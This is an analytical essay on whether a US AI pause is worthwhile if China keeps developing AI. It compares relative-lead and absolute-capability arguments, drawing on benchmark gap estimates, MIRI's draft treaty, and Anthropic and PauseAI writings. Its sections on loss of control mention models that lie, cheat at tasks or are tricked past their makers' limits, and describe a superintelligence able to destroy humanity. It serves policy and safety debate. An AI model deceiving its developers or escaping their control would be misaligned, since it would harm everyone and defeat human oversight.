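# Relative Lead or Absolute Capability: What Decides the Value of an AI Pause with Holdouts

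## What a pause with holdouts is, and how large the gap is now

An AI pause is a halt to the research and training that would make the most capable AI systems more capable. Existing systems stay in use. People who call for a pause expect AI to eventually reach a danger threshold, the level of capability at which it could cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where that threshold lies. The catastrophe could come from loss of control, meaning AI systems act against their developers' wishes in ways people cannot stop, or from misuse by people who want to do harm. Pacing is a milder measure in which a country or company deliberately advances its AI more slowly than it could. A holdout is a state that keeps advancing its AI while others pause.

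In most discussions, the United States is the leader, the state with the most capable AI when the pause begins, and China is the holdout. Suppose the US pauses, China doesn't, and an analyst estimates that Chinese companies will catch up in a year. Is that a reason not to pause?

Whether this estimate counts for or against a pause depends on what the pause is for, so two people can agree on every fact about Chinese AI and still disagree about the pause. On the relative-lead view, a pause is good or bad according to how it changes the order and distance between leader and holdout. The estimate then counts against the pause, because in twelve months the US loses its whole lead and China is well placed to build whatever comes next. On the absolute-capability view, what matters is whether and when anyone crosses the danger threshold. The estimate then counts in the pause's favor, because for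 about a year nobody anywhere builds a system more capable than those already running, which is roughly what the pause was meant to achieve.

### Raw lead and catch-up time

The raw lead is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the holdout has now, which can be measured from the record of past releases. The catch-up time is how many months the holdout would need, once the leader stops, to reach the level at which the leader stopped (the frozen frontier). It has to be forecast, because the leader has not stopped yet. "China will draw level in a year" is a claim about catch-up time, and does not mean that China is a year behind.

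Some invented scores show how raw lead and catch-up time can differ. Suppose the best American system scores 160 on a capability scale, the best Chinese one scores 153, and American scores have been rising by 14 points a year. The US passed 153 six months ago, so its raw lead is six months. Now suppose it stops at 160. If Chinese companies climb at 14 points a year, they need six months to cover the remaining 7 points, and catch-up time equals raw lead. If they climb at only 7 points a year, they need twelve months, so the analyst's "year" is consistent with a raw lead of six months. If they steal the American model, they may need almost no time.

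The holdout's speed may change when the leader stops, because part of its progress is diffusion, meaning whatever it copies, steals or distills from the leader (distilling a model means training another one on its answers). The rest is its own research. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), expected that the gap between American and Chinese models would be bigger without distillation. A leader that has stopped produces nothing new to distill, but the holdout can still copy everything the leader has already built.

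### How the question became live in 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which immediately ranked first on a public leaderboard for front-end coding, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Twelve days after the release, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

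In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Discussion immediately turned to China. Experts assessed the companies' commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A day later, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap between US and Chinese models "narrow and fragile".

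The political reply was that an American slowdown hands the lead to China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, put this bluntly, arguing that any killer robot should be American instead of Chinese. Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator had raised the stakes of the race before the September calls, at a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. He predicted that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure would likely win the 21st century. Some who do not oppose slowing down share the worry about losing the lead. Anthropic, for example, has argued that democracies must lead in AI.

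Most advocates of a pause want a mutual one that includes China. The July letter, for instance, asked for an international effort. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reported on a Harvard forum in October where Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, discussed the prospects for an agreement. He did not think China was ready for one on "pacing the frontier", though he expected that the two countries would have to come to the table eventually. A pause with holdouts is therefore seldom anyone's first choice. Advocates fall back on it if China declines, and critics raise it as their main objection to a pause.

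A few people defend going first. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Abu Baker (2026) argued that the opening phase of a slowdown needs no treaty, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could stop for about a month without risking the American lead. If the raw lead is six months and China keeps its present speed, a one-month halt would leave a lead of five months. The argument depends on the lead being about that size, though, because the same halt would erase a three-week lead.

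### The US lead in months

Sullivan put the American lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so", an informed judgment for which he gave no method. On the same stage, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on US technological competitiveness, agreed that the US was ahead at the frontier but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck".

Anyone can check estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Harder benchmarks give more information about the strongest models, and a statistical fit places all models on a common scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The gap is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first US model with a higher score. In a reply to Abu Baker,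 the LessWrong user StanislavKrym calculated this gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, and got exactly six months. The same method works for three Chinese models from the spring, using scores from a mid-2026 Epoch AI table.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | US model already above it | Release | Raw lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 5 months |
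| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19, 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 came out within a week of each other, but on the index the US lead is eight and a half months over DeepSeek V4 and five months over Kimi K2.6. The shorter figure is the relevant one for a pause, because the holdout's best model sets the gap. This affects how to read the US government's estimate. Its testing center, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains, from cybersecurity to mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind, which is close to the index's figure for that model. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had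 evaluated, but it was not the strongest Chinese model on the index even in the week it came out.

The gap is similar over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

These dates are all less certain than they look. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so old scores move a little. In the mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, just below the 162 that Kimi K3.1 Pro later received. If that score had not changed, the first US model above the Chinese one would have been a later release, and the lead would have been shorter than six months. Each score also has a wide margin of error. The interval for Qwen3.7-Max runs from about 151 to 160, which is about eight months of frontier progress at recent rates. Much of that error is probably common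 to all the top models and cancels when they are compared (the interval for Gemini 3 Pro is nearly identical), but the scores are still not precise enough to settle a difference of one month.

The measured lead also depends on whether it is counted from a model's publication date or its release date. The same table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on December 20, 2024 and released on April 16, 2025, so counting from publication makes the lead almost four months longer. If American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do, release dates understate the American lead. Benchmarks may understate it too, because many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

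Estimates of the gap varied most for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), using a different index, scored the model at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had come out seven and twelve weeks earlier, implying a gap of two or three months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practice.

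Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different skills. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, Kimi K3 led every tested model in front-end coding but reached only about 39 percent on the hardest expert-level problems of the FrontierMath benchmark, far behind the best American systems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reported that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. Hacking skill is much more relevant to the danger threshold than front-end coding, so the very short estimates of the gap deserve less weight here than the July headlines gave them.

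Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the raw lead in autumn 2026, though anything from about three to nine months is defensible.

It is harder to estimate how much capability a six-month lead represents. Epoch AI calculated that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. Six months is therefore about seven points at the faster rate and three at the slower one. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that AI could complete, on the evaluator METR's measure. If that still holds, a model six months ahead at the faster rate can complete tasks about two and a half times as long. Thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, writing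 that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

Converting a difference in scores into months can mislead as well. In 2026 the best open-weight models, Chinese or not, lagged closed ones by an average of eight points and four months, according to Epoch AI. At the frontier's average speed of 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so dividing by an average speed need not give the same answer as looking up past release dates. A percentage is even less useful. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, which could be a few weeks or most of a year depending on how fast the underlying score climbs.

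The newest reports suggest that the gap may widen. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had missed its November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One of them partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and thought new US restrictions on computing could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power overseas. A day later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. These are forecasts, and Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week. If the forecasts prove right,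 the American lead will grow even without a pause, and an estimate of catch-up time made in July will be too short by the following spring.

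## The case that a dangerous system is the same catastrophe whoever builds it

On the absolute-capability view, a six-month lead has little value because the leader can't do much good with it. An AI system past the danger threshold would be a catastrophe for everyone, including the country that built it. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The "it" is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

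Proponents of this view argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that an uncontrolled one would do harm everywhere, whatever its builder's nationality. They conclude that the aim should be to stop anyone from building one.

### The argument step by step

In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that modern techniques do not yield AIs that do what their operators intend. They argue that fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but with a superintelligence there would be no chance to try again after the first serious error. They compare AI engineers unfavorably with the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, though they neglected the manual.

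In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that developers don't write an AI's behavior line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing what their makers forbid, and models sometimes lie or cheat at tasks despite developers' best efforts.

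This is good evidence that current training is unreliable, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower.

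The harm would be global almost by definition. The draft treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". If nobody controlled such a system, it would not serve its builder's interests. It might kill people to prevent them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Scher and colleagues distinguish this danger from AI-driven surveillance, unemployment and misuse, which they think humanity could probably survive.

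Most of the disagreement is about which country builds the system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." If no builder has more than a 5 percent chance of keeping control, replacing the worst builder with the best improves humanity's odds by at most five percentage points. But if the best builder has a 50 percent chance and the worst has 30, the choice improves the odds by 20 points, which is hard to call irrelevant. The claim that the builder doesn't matter therefore depends on how hopeless control is, not on how bad losing it would be, since a catastrophe could be equally bad in American and Chinese hands and still be much more likely in one of them.

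The step also fits loss of control much better than misuse. Some systems past the danger threshold would do harm because a person asked them to, and that risk depends heavily on the builder's decisions. A model that can help design a pandemic pathogen is far more dangerous if its builder lets anyone download it than if it runs on a guarded server.

If a dangerous system would be equally catastrophic whichever country built it, a lead is valuable only for the time or bargaining power it provides. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as one of the drawbacks of their plan, and accept it.

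### Who holds the strong claim

The strong version of this view is that it makes no difference who builds a dangerous system, while the weaker version is that who builds it matters less than when one is first built.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, no matter who the builder is. According to *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of their book, this prediction covers a superintelligence built in circumstances much like today's, with methods close to current ones. If someone solved the control problem first, it could matter who built the system. The reviewer agrees with the thesis but would add "probably" before "dies".

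The draft treaty comes from the same institute, but its case relies on a much weaker claim. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. They also allow that somebody might build an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals its developers intended, and that perhaps one to ten people would then hold unrivaled power. In that case it matters a great deal who those people are. They even expect that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, which would not be a hard choice for someone who fully accepted the strong claim.

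PauseAI, an international volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt, is closer to the weaker claim, although some of its language is absolute. Its *Building the Pause Button* says that creating a superintelligence puts "every single life on earth" at risk. But its *Mitigating pause failures* says it is lucky, in a way, that the biggest AI companies have safety as part of their culture, and discusses the worry that a pause would let less careful companies catch up. PauseAI's answer is that the pause would last until developers can prove AI safe, so nobody should be building unsafe AI afterwards. That answer works for companies bound by the pause but doesn't address a holdout.

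*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also takes the weaker position. It argues that it would be best for everyone to cooperate on making AI safe, and that "second-best would be for the good guys to win a race". But it doubts that the relative power of today's leaders would matter much after a singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology), even if the AI stayed aligned.

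*China won’t win the AI race*, a 2026 LessWrong post, asks whether people who fear a rogue superintelligence should reverse the usual ranking of builders and want China ahead, since the Communist Party guards its own power so jealously that it might be more willing to stop. Its author's gut feeling was still no. Anyone persuaded by the argument has given up the strong claim that it makes no difference who builds a dangerous system.

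### An argument from the racers' own assumptions

Readers who find the strong claim overconfident can reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the two assumptions that motivate it hold: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

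The danger begins before anyone finishes building a superintelligence. An American system that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's existence, so Beijing would have good reason to sabotage or attack American data centers during development. Katzke and Futerman see only a few reasons China might not do so. China might not grasp the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The US might keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at the scale required. Or China might think it can win, but then the race is close and the US could lose it.

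Even if the US does finish, a decisive advantage would require an extremely fast jump in capability, because other states could keep up with gradual progress by building their own systems. Developers are also most likely to lose control during such a jump, and a system able to defeat a superpower's military would be an existential threat to its owner too. Even if the developers kept control, the people running the system would have more power at home than democratic checks and balances could contain.

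The link between advantage and speed is the best part of the paper. It shows that control is hardest in the scenario where winning is most valuable, though it doesn't show that loss of control is likely. The argument is weaker against people who want a lead for ordinary economic or military reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and think the US can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

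They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The strong claim implies that states face a different choice from either of these.

| How a state sees its situation | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
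|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Race |
| Strong claim | Hold back | Hold back |

A known holdout is a rival that races, so the right-hand column applies to a pause with holdouts. Katzke and Futerman's model therefore supports a verified agreement much more strongly than a unilateral pause. Only someone who accepts the strong claim has a reason to hold back even when a rival races, because under that claim racing just makes the disaster happen sooner.

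### Why a weak holdout still counts

On the absolute-capability view, a country can't ignore a competitor that is far behind, as it could in most rivalries, because one dangerous system built anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues draw a contrast with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons anyway, and North Korea left. The world has lived with those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence built by one non-signatory comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

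Winning the race would not remove the problem either. According to a commenter's summary of the LessWrong essay *Contain and verify*, even if America built safe powerful AI first, China or anyone else could still develop the same capability later.

A holdout does need enough chips and expertise to build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the US and China without global enforcement would last a couple of years before the next developer did. Both figures remain in the conference version of the paper, which came out in July 2026. The six-month figure assumes that Chinese companies keep their present pace. A developer could also match the frozen frontier without crossing the danger threshold, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the current frontier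 is from superintelligence.

Weaker states become able to build a dangerous system as training requires less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the number of computing operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. At the speeds they assume, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could train it in about four months. They think intelligence services could probably find a data center of that size. After five years on the same trend, training would take 243 times fewer operations, and 1,000 chips could finish it in five days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find a data center that small.

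The trend would presumably slow if most of the world's AI researchers stopped work, which is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. But researchers in a holdout would continue.

### How the MIRI agreement treats states outside it

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It is governed by an executive council, initially made up of the US and China. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two countries could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join.

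Members refuse by default to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the treaty, and sales of other advanced chips need authorization. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors monitor its use, but the coalition could withdraw that access too. The treaty encourages members to gather intelligence on outsiders but doesn't require it.

If credible evidence shows that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies. After that, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or strike data centers. It must keep the action proportionate, publish the conditions for ending it, and not use it to annex territory or change a government. A state that leaves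 the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and members may still act against it afterwards.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that stopping a determined holdout may require military force, and that saving the human race would justify even a war if the other side escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

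Under this plan, the coalition pauses and also tries to stop the holdout. That is plausible against a small state facing Washington and Beijing together, but the plan fits badly when China is the holdout. The treaty's council needs China as a member, and an American strike on a nuclear power's data centers could start the war that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Denying China chips is less dangerous, although Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging chip supply chain.

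### If the holdout crosses anyway

If the US pauses and China doesn't, a Chinese company may build the system everyone feared. The pause would then have saved no one, and the US would have given up its position for nothing. This is the most serious objection to a pause with holdouts, and many advocates partly agree with it. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the pause supporter repeatedly explains that she wants a mutual pause and doesn't think a unilateral one would work, but her opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause.

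The objection does little to weaken the strong claim, because if the US had kept going, it would have built the fatal system itself, and sooner. Pausing gives up whatever benefits better AI would have brought in the meantime, but it doesn't reduce the chance of survival. The objection is much more serious for the weaker claim. The US might have had a better chance than China of keeping control (this depends on developers' actual safety practices), and the pause gave up that advantage. Someone who holds the weaker claim has to show that the pause achieved something that outweighs this loss.

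A pause gives everyone some extra months or years of life and gives researchers longer to work on control. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years might well be enough. An American pause would add only about six months if China kept its pace, which is very little by either standard. How much researchers could learn during a pause is also in doubt. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from when GPT-4 was the strongest model, argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to testing their ideas on existing models, when progress depends on feedback from new ones. Researchers in 2026 have far more capable systems to study, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

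The time is worth more if the holdout changes its mind during it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any government that understands the danger to want a ban, out of fear for its own survival. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it thought superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong. The holdout acts on its own estimate, though, and many AI researchers put the risk at around 5 percent, so a government could reach the same figure without being especially ignorant.

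PauseAI's *FAQ* makes a similar case about China, arguing that a government so intent on control has even more reason than others to fear AI that nobody can control. It adds that China has stricter AI rules than almost any other country, did not allow chatbots until September 2023, and was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. This dated evidence shows that Beijing was once willing to hold its companies back for domestic reasons, but those companies have since released models close to the American frontier.

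PauseAI's main request is a treaty that China signs too, but in its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) says that individual countries can and should pause immediately, above all the US, where nearly all the leading companies are. It adds that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long if others don't follow. An American pause is thus meant as a first step, and its value depends on whether China also pauses.

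If China races mainly because it expects the US to race, the two countries are in a trust dilemma, and a visible American halt would remove China's motive. That gives some reason to hope that China would pause too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, or that either side would accept a freeze it couldn't verify. A unilateral American pause partly addresses the first doubt, since the lead would shrink every month that China kept working, but it doesn't make verification easier. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and Beijing may suspect that a halt it can't confirm is a cover for continued work.

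A pause may also slow the holdout directly, because the holdout builds partly on the leader's work. PauseAI gives the example of the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, although it does so to argue for limits on publishing new algorithms. The Transformer made possible virtually all recent progress in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If an American company would have found the next idea of that size, a pause delays it for everyone. But China already has the Transformer and every other published method, and a Chinese company may find the next such idea itself.

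## The case that it matters who is ahead

People who take the relative-lead view think that whoever builds very powerful AI has a fair chance of keeping control of it, so it matters a great deal whether the builder is American or Chinese. Their three main arguments are that a leader with a margin can be careful without falling behind, that the leader sets the rules and may gain lasting power, and that a lead deters attack and coercion.

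Supporters usually make all three arguments at once, but a country that wants to be careful has to use up some of the lead it would need to keep to set rules or deter attack.

### Time to be careful

Suppose an American company trains a system that seems close to the danger threshold and wants six months to test it before building anything stronger. If China is two years behind and keeps its pace, the company can run the tests and the US will still be eighteen months ahead. If China is two months behind, the same delay puts the US four months behind, so the company will be tempted to skip the tests and the government will be tempted to let it.

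In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic argues that when Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models without sensible precautions, and governments put off regulation for fear of losing ground. It thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models.

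On this argument, a country's lead allows it to be cautious but also limits how cautious it can be. Amodei drew that conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The argument works only if American companies hurry because they fear China, but they also race one another. A two-year lead over China would do little to slow Anthropic down if OpenAI were two weeks behind it. Amodei sees this problem, and wants companies within democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. The argument also depends on companies using the extra time for safety, when they could just as easily use it for new products.

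The lead also has to be long enough for researchers to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it if researchers used the time well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, even a two-year lead is much too short for that and can at most make a dangerous project somewhat less dangerous.

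The follower may later reach the same capability with fewer precautions (Anthropic argues that Chinese companies are less careful). American caution then helps only if China copies the safety methods or the American system can defend people against the Chinese one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. But if attack turns out to be much easier than defense, the leader's caution only delays a disaster.

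Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead makes anyone safer. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he cites a theoretical model of an AI race by Armstrong and others. When each team's progress is private, adding more teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at higher ones. This result concerns the number of teams, not the distance between them, so it only weakly supports Ding's doubt. His argument that researchers should look more closely at whether such a lead improves safety is stronger.

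### Setting the rules

Anthropic also argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for how everyone develops and uses it. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and run much of the world economy. More countries want to side with the US, the best researchers move there, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, all of which add to the lead.

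In the worse scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but they are cheap and good enough for Huawei and Alibaba data centers to spread through lower-cost markets. Beijing gains a lot of influence without ever taking the lead. This complicates the argument, because it means a lead in capability is not enough to set the rules. Anthropic accepts this and says that faster adoption could outweigh having less intelligent models. A pause would leave the US free to compete on adoption, since existing systems would stay in use.

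The more alarming version of the argument is that an authoritarian ruler with powerful AI might never lose power. Such rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse or rebel. Anthropic warns that powerful AI may remove that dependence. If it does, a few months' lead at the wrong moment could matter for generations.

A ruler can do this at home with AI that is good enough, though, even if it isn't the world's best. An American lead would therefore protect Chinese citizens only if it permanently kept that level of capability from Beijing. The lead matters more for people elsewhere. Anthropic expects that if China led the frontier, its exports of surveillance technology, and the support these give other autocrats, would harm them.

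Ding considers this a big leap. In ChinAI he agrees that AI surveillance is a real concern, but compares the prediction to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and he sees no more reason to expect Chinese technology to make free countries repressive. He also doubts that the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American startup, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The internet comparison is a good warning against assuming that a technology spreads its makers' politics, but it is less reassuring about governments that already want to repress people and lack the means.

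The most important premise for a pause is that a lost lead stays lost. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", but it also says the US has only a limited time to secure its position. Both can be true if a lead compounds. Anthropic thinks it does, because more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors. If leads do not compound, the US could fall behind during a pause and overtake China again afterwards.

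The argument also assumes that the US would use its power better than China would. That is plausible while American courts, elections and a free press constrain the people in charge, but as Katzke and Futerman warned, the project might become too powerful for them to constrain.

### Deterring attack

A country with much better AI than its rivals could find holes in its rivals' computer systems before they did, and could field better drones and weapons. Supporters argue that if that country does not want to attack anyone, its lead keeps the peace. If China leads, the danger is that it will threaten or attack others. In a passage of his September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warned that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

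Anthropic's best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

Ding grants in ChinAI that this has some validity, because Chinese regulations may require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. But the regulations are unclear about who must report, and he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Firefox's developers, who had early access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This supports Ding's view of defense, but it also supports the case for being first, since early access lets developers fix their software before others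 have the model.

People who expect superintelligence soon make a much stronger claim about deterrence. They compare the advantage from superintelligence with that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and which destroyed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into ten years, each year of lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth five years, which is useful but hardly decisive. It would be decisive only if progress were several times faster still.

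All of this requires the leader to turn a better model into working military power before the rival gets a similar model. Anthropic says this takes "weeks, not years". According to ChinAI, Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding's own research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Hacking fits Anthropic's claim best, because an attacker needs no factory. Drones fit it much less well because, as Bauschard points out, someone has to source the minerals, make the parts and train the units. China may be better at some of that, regardless of who has the best model.

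A lead also deters only if the rival responds to its weakness by backing down, rather than with the sabotage that Katzke and Futerman warned about. Bauschard adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan while it still could. A lead that threatens China's survival is the most likely to frighten it, so a moderate lead may deter better than a huge one.

Another objection is that China may not intend to attack anybody. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. That is logically correct, but besides China's form of government, Anthropic cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence of hostile espionage and of military ambition,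 which many states have, but it falls well short of showing that China plans to dominate other countries.

If the US only needs to deter China from coercing it, rough equality might be enough, as it was between the nuclear superpowers. In that case, a pause that ended with the two countries level would do little harm to US security. It would do much more harm if the US had to be far enough ahead to win outright. Bauschard takes the more modest position that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves, so the US can't simply stop while China continues.

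### Are the premises about China asserted or shown?

The arguments are most urgent if AI will transform the world very soon. Anthropic expects it to do so by 2028, and thinks decisions made in 2026 will determine who leads. In ChinAI, Ding calls this dogma. He used to be an evangelical Christian, and compares Anthropic's urgency to preachers' warnings that the end times are near. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and jokes that it is "always two years away from being two years away". That complaint is a little unfair, since both forecasts would be right if the AI arrived in 2027.

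His more serious point is that policy should be different if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. Export controls would then have time to backfire, because China could build its own chip industry and supply chains that no future control could reach. The same reasoning suggests that a pause would sacrifice less, since a six-month lead in 2026 would be a poor predictor of who will be ahead in 2036.

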